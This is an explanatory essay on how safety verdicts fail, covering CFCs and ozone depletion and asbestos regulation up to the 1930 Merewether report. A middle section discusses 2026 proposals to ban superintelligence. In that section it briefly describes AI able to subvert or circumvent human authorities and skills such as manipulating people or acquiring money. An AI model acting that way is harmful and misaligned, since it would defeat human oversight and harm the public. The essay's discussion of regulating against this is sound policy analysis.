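# Unforeseen Harms and Underestimated Hazards in Failed Safety Verdicts

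## What a safety verdict claims and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety verdict is a judgement by experts or a regulator that people may use a technology because its harms are absent or acceptably small. Drugs, aircraft, food additives and industrial chemicals all reach the public because of such verdicts, and most of the verdicts hold up. A few have failed badly, either because the people who made them did not know of the hazard or because they knew of it and underestimated it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, are an example of the first kind of failure. Chemists and manufacturers thought for decades that CFCs were close to harmless, and nobody described how they could damage the ozone layer until 1974. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral used for insulation, is an example of the second. Doctors had described the danger of its dust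 long before governments stopped permitting it.

### Three claims in one verdict

The certifier, who examines the evidence and gives the verdict, commits to three claims, even if the certificate states none of them. For a domestic gas boiler, the certifier lists the ways it could hurt someone, such as exploding, burning a child's hand or filling a bedroom with carbon monoxide. Each entry is a harm mechanism, a chain of steps that leads from the technology to the harm. The *completeness claim* is that the list leaves out nothing serious. The *size claim* is that each harm on the list is small in real use, not only on a test bench. Real use includes a house with a half-blocked flue and an owner who skips the annual service. The *control claim* is that the safeguards, such as the valve that cuts off the gas when the flame dies, will work for as long as the boiler is in use.

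A verdict needs all three claims to be true. If the completeness claim is false because nobody had described the harm mechanism when the certifier signed, the failure is an unforeseen mechanism. If the size or control claim is false, the failure is an underestimated known hazard. The certifier had listed the danger but misjudged how large it was, how far it reached or how well anyone could contain it. The size and control claims often depend on each other. A certifier may concede that a hazard would be enormous without safeguards and base the whole verdict on those safeguards, as people do with nuclear reactors.

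The completeness claim depends on a different kind of evidence from the other two claims. An engineer can test the cut-off valve ten thousand times and become very sure of the control claim, but she learns almost nothing from those tests about a mechanism she has not thought of. The safety file and the certifier's confidence can therefore grow every year while the support for completeness stays the same.

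### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The best-known attempt to sort these states of knowledge comes from a collection of historical case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the cases together, defines three conditions. Under *risk*, assessors know every possible outcome and can assign each a probability. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no adequate basis for the probabilities, perhaps because the activity is new or its setting too complex. Under *ignorance*, some of the possible outcomes are unknown. The conclusions of the volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, give dated examples of each condition and match it with a kind of public action.

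| Condition | Harms known? | Probabilities known? | Examples | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | Asbestos as a cause of respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma, from 1965 | Prevention: eliminate exposure to the dust |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance to them in people, from 1969 | Precautionary prevention: reduce exposure while the odds are still unknown |
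| Ignorance | No | No | CFCs and the ozone layer before 1974; asbestos and mesothelioma before 1959 | Precaution: monitor for the long term, treat traits such as persistence as warnings, avoid dependence on a single technology |

Asbestos appears twice, and that is the most useful thing in the table. The categories describe what people knew at a given date about a given harm; they do not describe substances. Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. On the agency's dating, a regulator who approved asbestos in 1950 made two different mistakes with one signature. He underestimated the lung disease for which evidence had been building since the nineteenth century, and he left off his list a cancer that he had no way of putting on it. To call asbestos simply "the known hazard" is a convenient shorthand, and for the first half of the century it is only partly right. (The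 agency gives no label to the years between 1959 and 1965. Presumably they belong under uncertainty, with the cancer described and its frequency still unsettled.)

Ignorance in this scheme corresponds closely to a false completeness claim. Risk and uncertainty correspond more loosely to an underestimated known hazard, because they describe the knowledge available, which a regulator can use well or badly. A regulator may use bad figures when good ones exist, or count on masks that workers take off in the heat. The agency's categories therefore show where a known hazard could be underestimated, but not whether anyone underestimated it.

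Someone had assessed the risks, formally or informally, in every one of the agency's cases. The editors judged that the assessors had neglected the near certainty that something would lie outside the scope of the assessment. By their account, nobody before 1974 had recognised even the possibility of an ozone hole, let alone its likelihood. The cases are a poor guide to how often assessments miss a hazard, since the agency was looking for lessons from things that had gone wrong. But they show that a certifier can carry out a respectable assessment without ever examining the completeness claim.

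### Who was ignorant

The editors also distinguish *societal ignorance*, in which nobody has the relevant knowledge, from *institutional ignorance*, in which the knowledge exists somewhere in society but has not reached the people who decide. The agency found institutional ignorance in most of its cases and considered it easier to remedy, through better communication and learning between institutions. Dealing with societal ignorance requires scientific research, and enough variety and flexibility in the technologies a society uses to limit the damage if one of them proves unexpectedly harmful.

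Suppose a toxicologist has published a harm mechanism in a journal the certifiers never read. Their list is incomplete, and the eventual harm will surprise them completely. Under this distinction, the mechanism still counts as a known hazard that the certifiers in effect valued at zero, not as an unforeseen one, because somebody had described it. Only societal ignorance produces unforeseen mechanisms in the strict sense. A certifier who says "nobody could have known" is therefore making a claim about everybody, which takes more proof than a claim about the committee.

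Some failures that look like ignorance are neither kind of error. The agency lists bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) among its examples of societal ignorance, which seems fair for much of the story. But British officials identified the disease in cattle in 1986, and their early position depended in part on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Research to check that belief began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Throughout, the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence, when nobody was looking for any. The possibility of transmission from cow to calf was obvious, so on that point officials were making an untested claim about the size of the risk.

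Even a correct warning published by an official body can have little effect on later safety verdicts. In the 1960s the Swann Committee, a group of experts in the United Kingdom, anticipated many of the later problems with resistance from antibiotics in animal feed, but by the agency's account researchers did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s.

### A verdict that nobody has given yet

Both kinds of failure now matter for artificial intelligence because a prominent proposal would make the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, depend on a safety verdict. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter with 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing such systems. Its signatories would not lift the prohibition before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be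 done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, dates the letter to October 2025 in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and counts among its signatories Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

That first condition is a safety verdict with the scientific community as certifier. "Controllably" is the control claim. "Safely" has to cover the other two claims, that the harms on the scientists' list are small and that the list is complete. The statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree or what evidence they should have seen. This is a minor fault in a text of a few lines whose stated purpose is to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. A legislature that adopted the condition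 would have to fill these gaps, though, and allow for the possibility that broad agreement is wrong. A survey of chemists in 1970 would probably have found that CFCs met the same condition.

Legislators in two countries have since proposed bans. In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible.

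The bill's prospects are poor. The government declined to support it while "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, and his office replied that a ban is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to get much further, since bills from individual members rarely become law without government backing.

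The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both versions are in committee. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, and one of the original sponsors, Yassamin Ansari, renewed the call for a ban the next day, as Tom's Hardware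 reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Despite the new majority, the present bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and President Trump, who opposes licensing for new models, could veto it if it passed.

### Who would judge, and by what method

Neither proposal adopts the Statement's condition. Sanders and Casar describe their ban as permanent. The British text that ControlAI published before the bill's introduction, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has no procedure for lifting the prohibition, and developers could make very little use of their own safety arguments under it. Someone who intentionally works towards superintelligence could not argue in his defence that he had followed a voluntary code for limiting the risk. If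 the charge is recklessness, the court would disregard extra precautions the developer had designed to manage the dangers of superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. Evidence that he had tried to limit the risk could still count at sentencing, where the maximum is life imprisonment.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would still require safety verdicts on systems just below the line, because someone has to decide that a given model is not superintelligent. The line is not obvious even to the people drawing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version introduced three weeks later requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders,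 Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that equals human experts in many fields and surpasses them in few would have fallen under the first wording but might well escape the second.

In the American design, the new department would certify advanced models by inspecting and approving them before release, and it could order a dangerous system taken off the internet or made inoperative (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). Companies would also need a charter from the department to build or sell such models, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A board of AI experts would give independent scientific advice, but the department would make the decision. The pause could end once officials were in post and rules existed, without agreement from any body of scientists.

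The British draft is more explicit about method. It requires the Home Secretary to write rules to stop developers from materially improving their systems' abilities in four "precursor skills": attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Before making those rules, the Home Secretary must lay a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament, and must review it at least every six months. The assessment must set out the threat models, including the pathways by which a developer's work could improve one of the skills, explain how each precaution reduces the risk, and give evidence that the precautions together provide "a reasonable degree of assurance". It must also justify the rules as no more restrictive than the threats require.

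This is a serious attempt at the control claim, and the Home Secretary would at least have to write down a list of threats that others can criticise. But the Home Secretary would only have to show that the precautions are adequate against every pathway on the list, not that the list is complete. ControlAI did leave some room for surprises, provided somebody notices the problem in time. The Home Secretary could add further skills by regulation, and if one of the skills approached a dangerous level, could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule.

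## How chlorofluorocarbons passed as safe until 1974

CFCs were first judged safe about forty years before anyone described how they could do serious harm. The people who introduced the gases were not obviously careless. They asked sensible questions and got answers that are still correct.

### What the chemists checked

CFCs are simple molecules, made by replacing all the hydrogen atoms in a hydrocarbon such as methane with chlorine and fluorine. The Belgian chemist Frederic Swarts began making them in 1891. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) reports that Swarts filed no patents, and that he saw no commercial use for the compounds because they reacted with almost nothing.

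Refrigerator makers had a use for that property. Their machines circulated ammonia, sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or dimethyl ether, and when a pipe corroded or broke, the escaping gas could poison the household or start a fire. In the 1930s a team at General Motors under Thomas Midgley scaled up Swarts's method to produce CFCs, chiefly CCl₃F and CCl₂F₂, which the industry calls CFC-11 and CFC-12. These boiled at a conveniently low temperature and did not burn, poison people or break down. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* describes them as "miracle compounds" that promised to be safe and even environmentally friendly, unlike refrigerants that had killed people.

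All the safety checks tested whether gas leaking into a kitchen would choke someone or catch fire, and CFCs would do neither. The size claim was therefore true for every harm on the list, and the control claim hardly mattered, because a gas that is harmless when a pipe breaks needs no safeguard against a broken pipe. Few products have so strong a safety case. A certifier choosing between CFCs and ammonia for a family refrigerator would have been right to choose CFCs. Only the completeness claim was false, and no laboratory bench test could have shown that it was.

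The uses of CFCs then changed. A refrigerator keeps its gas in a sealed loop, so the original question was what would happen if the loop failed. Freon, the trade name for CFCs, had 15 percent of the refrigerant market by 1938. DuPont then found that it was also an ideal propellant for sprays, and by 1968 annual sales of aerosol cans using it had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning. Manufacturers also used CFCs to blow foam, dissolve substances and put out fires. A spray can, unlike a refrigerator, releases the gas by design. But a certifier who rechecked the list of known harms would have found no reason to reopen the verdict, because the list concerned people breathing the gas or igniting it, and neither was a problem.

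Production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew accordingly, from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 tonnes in 1974. Schummer bases these figures on the manufacturers' own reports. The fortyfold increase amounts to a doubling about every five and a half years.

### How an inert gas reaches the ozone layer

Three main processes remove gases from the lower atmosphere: rain washes them out, sunlight breaks them up, and other molecules react with them. Ammonia and sulphur dioxide are dangerous in a kitchen because they react readily with other substances, including lung tissue, and for the same reason they do not last long in the open air. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, and do not react with the molecules that break up methane there. The lack of reactivity that made them safe indoors therefore keeps them in the air for decades,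 long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, the calm layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres.

Most of the world's ozone is in the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light splits oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules to form ozone (O₃). The ozone absorbs more ultraviolet, breaks up and mostly forms again. The British geophysicist Sydney Chapman described this cycle in 1930. The cycle filters out most of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA, and life on land depends on this filtering.

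The stratosphere also receives ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 220 nanometres, which never reaches the ground and can break a CFC molecule.

| Step | Reaction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release | CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet → CClF₂ + Cl | Light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC |
| Attack | Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ | The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule |
| Return | ClO + O → Cl + O₂ | A free oxygen atom removes that atom, and the chlorine is free again |
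| Attack and return together | O₃ + O → 2 O₂ | The ozone has gone, and so has a free atom that could have made more |

The chlorine acts as a catalyst. Each round of reactions leaves it unchanged, so a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. It can leave the cycle by reacting with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but this can be as much as ten thousand times slower than its reaction with ozone, according to the figures that the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland used when they first described the mechanism in 1974. Other molecules can also free the chlorine from the hydrogen chloride again. The process ends permanently only when the chlorine compounds sink into the lower atmosphere and rain removes them.

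Molina and Rowland calculated that a CFC molecule would last between 40 and 150 years. Because so little was leaving the air, concentrations would keep rising for decades even if production stopped growing, reaching 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s. They also calculated that production at the 1972 rate would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second in the stratosphere over every square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Natural sources supply nitric oxide, the main natural catalyst of ozone destruction, at a comparable rate. Other researchers had estimated that an equal quantity of nitric oxide from high-flying aircraft would remove 6 percent of the ozone.

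The harm was also delayed. Mégie (2006), in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, put the average time from production to damage at ten years. A spray can releases its gas almost immediately, a refrigerator after several years and insulating foam sometimes after decades. The gas then takes another three to five years to reach the stratosphere and break up. At the growth rate of 1945 to 1974, the industry would have more than tripled in size by the time an average tonne of CFCs did any damage.

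### When each step became known

The best available test of whether anyone could have foreseen the harm is a knowledge timeline, a dated record of when someone first described each step of the harm mechanism and when the assessors learned of it.

| Date | What became known | Why somebody was looking |
|---|---|---|
| From 1891 | Swarts makes CFCs and finds them almost unreactive | To explore a new class of compounds |
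| 1930 | Chapman describes how ozone forms and decays | To explain the natural ozone layer |
| 1960s | Chapman's cycle predicts more ozone than there is, so something else must be destroying it | To check the theory against measurements |
| 1970–71 | Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston show that nitrogen oxides could be a catalyst for its destruction | To understand natural ozone, and out of concern about supersonic aircraft |
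| 1971 | James Lovelock finds CFCs in the air all the way to the Antarctic | To trace the movement of air between the hemispheres |
| By 1973 | Researchers consider chlorine as another catalyst | Out of concern about exhaust from the planned space shuttle |
| January 1974 | Molina and Rowland submit the complete mechanism to *Nature* | To find out what finally happens to CFCs |

Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented a detector that could find certain gases at one part in a trillion. He had already found CFCs over Ireland and saw that they would make a good tracer of air movement. Factories and customers were nearly all in the northern hemisphere, so any CFCs in the south must have crossed the equator with the air. A British funding agency rejected his proposal because its experts did not believe that anyone could measure such low concentrations, least of all with a home-made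 instrument. He went anyway, found the gases at every latitude, and concluded that nothing was removing them. Molina and Rowland later noted that the quantity in the air roughly matched the total the industry had ever produced.

Lovelock was never looking for a danger in this work. Schummer writes that nobody at the time imagined any threat from such inert compounds.

Rowland, a physical chemist at the University of California, Irvine, read Lovelock's paper and obtained a grant to study what eventually happened to CFCs. When Molina joined him in the autumn of 1973, Rowland offered him the problem. Neither man had a background in meteorology. They finished in four months. According to Schummer, they did the work entirely by reading, because others had already published all the data they needed.

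Molina and Rowland relied on published data, much of it very new, and on some laboratory work of their own, which extended the measurements of how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light. The earlier absorption figures, the measurements of CFCs over the Atlantic, the speed of the reaction that frees chlorine to destroy more ozone, and the speed of the competing reaction between chlorine and methane had all been published in 1973. A chemist in 1968 could have guessed that CFCs would deplete ozone but could not have calculated the effect.

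### Unforeseeable, or only unasked?

Mégie thought that precaution had been "quite impossible" in the 1930s, because scientists did not fully identify and quantify the processes that keep ozone in balance until the end of the 1960s. This seems right for the 1930s. A chemist in 1935 who had read both Swarts and Chapman might have wondered where the new refrigerant would end up. But she would have had no instrument that could detect it in the open air, no measured reaction rates, and no reason to think that a few parts in a trillion of anything could matter forty kilometres up, since nobody had yet shown that a catalyst could destroy ozone there. She could have said only that a gas which nothing destroys must go somewhere. That would have been a good reason to be curious, and perhaps to keep watch, but it would not have identified a harm.

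The failure to recognize the danger is much harder to excuse in the years just before 1974. By then one group of scientists knew that chlorine could threaten ozone, but the source they worried about was the space shuttle, which had not yet flown. Lovelock knew that a chlorofluorocarbon, a gas that contains chlorine, had spread around the whole planet, and he was using it to study the wind. Industry was releasing hundreds of thousands of tonnes of it a year. Both findings had been published, but for a short time nobody connected them.

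Schummer suggests that one reason CFCs passed as safe was that many chemists believed a molecule's structure contains everything one needs to know about it. CFC molecules are so simple that chemists had known their structures completely for decades, which gave them an "illusion of perfect knowledge and safety". But a substance's capacity to destroy ozone also depends on where it goes, what light falls on it there and what else is in the air. Chemists who were not already thinking about the stratosphere could not have discovered the danger by studying the structure alone. Schummer concludes that a risk analysis is useless when the analysts do not yet know where to look.

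Schummer nevertheless argues that scientists have a moral duty to look for hazards. He starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who sees somebody drowning in a lake and must help if he can recognise the danger and act without undue sacrifice. Scientists can recognise some dangers that nobody else can, so they have a special duty to search for them and give warning. Schummer then imagines that Molina and Rowland had the means to find the CFC problem but did not bother, and that others found it much later. Many scientists would call that losing a race, but he thinks other people would reasonably ask why the two had cared so little about public welfare. In a harsher version, doctors first notice a rise in skin cancer, and researchers trace it to CFCs only after years of argument. Most people would then blame both the manufacturers and the scientists, although nobody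 in 1970 would have known more than people actually did.

The duty is plausible, but it gives less guidance than it appears to. Schummer concedes that the search for hazards has no end, because researchers would have to examine every combination of chemicals under every condition. They must therefore begin where they already suspect serious harm. In 1970, that rule would have ranked CFCs below almost every other industrial chemical, because they had passed every test. Schummer also points out that a hazard can look obvious once somebody has found it, which tempts people to blame those who missed it. So the duty could justify a general habit of asking odd questions about successful products, but it would hardly have led a particular chemist to ask this one.

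An official body might not have done better. Congress created the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, partly because of the debate about aircraft and the stratosphere, to examine new technologies for unwanted effects. Schummer doubts that an office with fixed departments would have found the CFC problem, which fell between physical chemistry and meteorology. The chemist who found it had a grant, the freedom to choose what to study, and a new paper about the air over the Atlantic to work from.

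In 1975, within about a year of scientists starting to ask what CFCs did in the atmosphere, Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that the chemicals are also powerful greenhouse gases. Morris recounts in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* that CFCs could rival carbon dioxide in warming the planet if emissions went unchecked. The original list of harms had therefore omitted at least two global ones.

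Judging by the timeline, ozone loss from CFCs was an unforeseen mechanism in the strict sense until 1974. For most of that period, nobody could have described it. Somebody could have done so during roughly the last year, when the numbers were in print, and arguably for two or three years before that, but nobody had asked whether CFCs could destroy ozone.

### Forecasts that kept changing

After *Nature* published the paper in June 1974, ozone loss was a known hazard, and a great many people studied it. *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), by the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, lists six earlier reports on the stratosphere and threats to it that the council had produced since 1975. Governments also acted unusually early. Schummer dates the US ban on CFCs in most spray cans to December 1978, while Morris gives 1976,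 which may be when officials announced it. On either date, nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so the case for the ban depended entirely on a prediction.

Forecasts of ozone loss kept changing. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that an Academy panel had more than doubled its forecast in three years. A British government report responded that scientists understood the subject too poorly for such estimates to mean much. The Academy then cut its forecast twice, according to *Ozone less endangered*, published in The Christian Science Monitor when the second cut came out.

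| Year | Forecast of eventual ozone loss if CFC emissions continued | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | Jacobs |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years | Jacobs |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | The Christian Science Monitor |

These forecasts came from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculate how gases mix up and down in it. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of a 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues attributed the large changes in the results to more accurate laboratory measurements of reaction rates and to the addition of reactions that modellers had previously overlooked. Such revisions are normal in a healthy science, but a newspaper reader in 1984 who had seen the predicted ozone loss fall from 16.5 percent to 2 or 4 percent in five years would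 naturally have drawn the conclusion in the Monitor's headline. DuPont had promised since 1974 to stop making CFCs if it saw credible evidence of harm, and forecasts like these made it easy for the company to keep waiting.

The 1985 chapter raised the estimate of ozone loss again. If emissions continued at the 1980 rate, the one-dimensional models gave a loss of about 5 to 8 percent. Newer two-dimensional models, which also distinguish between latitudes, gave a global average of about 9 percent and about 14 percent near the poles. The chapter put the recognised uncertainty at a factor of four or more and warned that a forecast of 7 percent could become 4 or 12 percent by 1988. In some scenarios, whether ozone increased or decreased depended on how much methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide the air would contain.

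Two groups had estimated the spread in predicted ozone loss by running their models many times, each time picking reaction rates at random from within the range of laboratory error. In one set of 329 runs at the then-current rate of emissions, the average loss was 6.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.5. This method measures only the uncertainty about reactions in the model. Johnston and colleagues wrote that other uncertainties "cannot be quantified".

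### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues published measurements from a British ground station in Antarctica. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary of the paper, ozone over the station was 5 to 30 percent lower in 1980 to 1984 than in 1957 to 1973, depending on the season. The one model with a comparable figure had calculated a loss of 2 to 3 percent in total ozone above the South Pole. The measured loss at its worst was about ten times as large, and it had already happened, whereas the Academy's forecasts concerned the distant future. Johnston and colleagues had no time to absorb the result, and they called it premature to do more than note it "with great interest".

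The explanation turned out to involve chemistry on solid and liquid surfaces. During the long polar winter, a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes so cold that thin clouds of ice and nitric acid form in the stratosphere. By then, most of the chlorine there is in two harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. These barely react with each other as gases, but they do react on the surface of the cloud particles. Among other products, this reaction forms chlorine molecules (Cl₂), which visible light can split.

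When the sun comes back in spring, it stays close to the horizon and its light takes a long slanting path through the atmosphere. Visible light gets through and frees the chlorine. Very little ultraviolet does, so almost no new ozone forms. The shortage of ultraviolet also means a shortage of free oxygen atoms, without which the return step in Molina and Rowland's cycle cannot work. In the polar spring the chlorine gets free by another route:

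2 ClO → ClOOCl → 2 Cl + O₂

Two molecules of chlorine monoxide pair up, light breaks the pair, and both chlorine atoms can destroy ozone again without any free oxygen atoms. For some weeks, ozone breaks down rapidly and hardly any forms.

Molina and Rowland left surface reactions out of their 1974 calculation and clearly acknowledged that "essentially nothing is known" about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere. The gap remained eleven years later. Johnston and colleagues listed several reactions that were very slow between gases but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment, beginning with the reaction between chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride. They thought it quite conceivable that such reactions took place on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, and asked for experiments. Without firm data, they could not justify including the reactions in the models,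 so the forecasts were the same as if the reactions did not occur.

The second surprise therefore does not fit neatly into either kind of failure. It was well known by 1985 that CFCs might destroy ozone, and the official forecasts greatly underestimated the loss over Antarctica, which makes this an underestimated known hazard. But the forecasts were wrong because they left out a whole mechanism. Specialists had named one part of it, the reaction of the two chlorine compounds on surfaces, but nobody had worked out the rest, which involved the polar clouds, the returning sun and the new cycle.

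The amount of chlorine also mattered. Mégie reports that it had risen from a natural level of about 0.55 parts per billion to 2 parts per billion by 1980, roughly when large polar ozone losses first appeared. The surface reactions made little difference until chlorine reached that level, then quickly came to dominate. A regulator studying the trend in Antarctic ozone up to the late 1970s would have found little cause for alarm.

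### What happened to the satellite readings

A 1977 US law, quoted in a report by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), ordered the agency to monitor the stratosphere "for the purpose of early detection" of changes. NASA had also operated an ozone-mapping instrument on a satellite since 1978, but the news of ozone loss came from a ground station.

The satellite instrument worked, and NASA must have kept its low readings, although in a popular version of the story the agency's computers threw them away. After Farman's paper, NASA went back to the satellite's record and confirmed the hole for the preceding years, which it could not have done without those readings. Schummer, who relies on two histories of the subject, cautiously suggests that NASA took the unusually low values for measurement errors for several years and had no routine for spotting patterns in the huge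 quantity of data that arrived each year. The forecasts may have contributed, since someone expecting a loss of 2 or 3 percent would tend to take a loss of 30 percent for an instrument fault.

NASA was not alone in this. In October 1982 the Japanese Antarctic station at Syowa recorded only about 200 units of ozone, equivalent to a layer 2 millimetres thick at ground level. According to a World Meteorological Organization chronology, specialists first heard of the measurement at a symposium in Halkidiki, Greece, and recognised its significance only the following year.

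Even after the ozone hole was confirmed, scientists took time to agree on its cause. Between August and November 1986, 18 researchers from four institutions made measurements at McMurdo, the American base in Antarctica. They reported that chlorine chemistry "probably plays an important role". That wording seems to reflect accurately what one season's measurements could support, though Morris treats it as timid. By late 1988 there was no serious doubt about the cause. That year, analysis of ground-station data also showed for the first time that ozone was declining worldwide.

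Governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper appeared. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which set the first binding international limits on CFCs. Farman (1990), in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

Mégie tried to estimate what better judgement would have achieved. In his scenario, governments halve world production of CFCs in 1978, instead of banning some sprays in a few countries, and halve it again about ten years later. Chlorine then levels off at about 1.9 parts per billion, just under the critical level of 2, and the Antarctic hole never becomes established. He put the extra cost at about 13 percent of what the world actually spent on replacing CFCs, or less if future savings are given more weight. The estimate depends on that critical level,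 and nobody in 1978 knew that it existed or that surface reactions would create it. A government following his scenario would have had to pay for the cuts based on forecasts of ozone loss that fell from 16.5 percent to 2 to 4 percent over the next six years.

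## How asbestos was judged manageable after its danger was known

Nobody could have warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer when they were new, but a British government inspector gave the first warning about asbestos in 1898, less than twenty years after commercial mining began in Canada. Britain did not ban asbestos until 1999. For most of the century in between, officials accepted that the dust was dangerous but believed employers could control it.

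### Warnings from 1898 to 1918

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers where it hung in the air, "as might have been expected". A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane also answered an argument that people in the industry were still using in the 1980s, that some workers had handled asbestos all their lives and were well. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has such survivors and that only a comparison of death rates would prove the harm. The inspectors had no time to make one. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection, that officials ignored these reports although nobody had refuted them.

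A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The patient said that ten people had been working in the carding room when he started there, and that the others had all died at about thirty. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government committee on industrial diseases. He added that he had heard factories were now taking considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The committee left asbestos off its list. In the same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. (Morris Greenberg, reviewing a history of the industry in Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001), gives 16 deaths in one factory's first five years.)

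Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, warns that a historian who collects scattered early remarks on asbestos can make officials seem far better informed than they were. The inspectors' remarks in 1899 filled fewer than six lines of a 536-page volume, and an 891-page standard work on dangerous trades mentioned asbestos once. This is a fair account of what a busy official would have noticed, but nobody checked the specific claim Murray's patient had made about deaths in one room of one factory.

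The Factory Department looked into asbestos again in 1917, found no new evidence and took no action. By 1918, however, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that conditions in the industry were harmful. The insurers probably knew little that the inspectors did not, but they needed less proof. They had only to suspect that they would lose money, while inspectors had to justify imposing costs on manufacturers. Insurers later lost this caution, and in the early 1990s Lloyd's of London came close to collapse under American pollution claims, many of them for asbestos.

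### The inquiry of 1928 and the rules of 1931

In 1924 a pathologist told an inquest that Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale, had died because asbestos particles scarred her lungs. Four years later doctors in Glasgow found similar scarring in an asbestos worker without tuberculosis, a disease that had confused earlier cases. The Factory Department then ordered a full inquiry.

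The inquiry led to Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930). Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 workers for asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos dust, and found it in 95 (26 percent).

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
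| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Gee and Greenberg give 66 percent for the longest-serving group, but the original figures work out to 81 percent, and The Independent reports 80. The overall rate among the workers Merewether examined was higher than in the trade as a whole because he deliberately chose many long-serving workers. After correcting for this, he put the trade's rate at just under one in eight. That was probably too low. All but one of the people he examined were at work on the day, so he missed those who had already left because they could not breathe.

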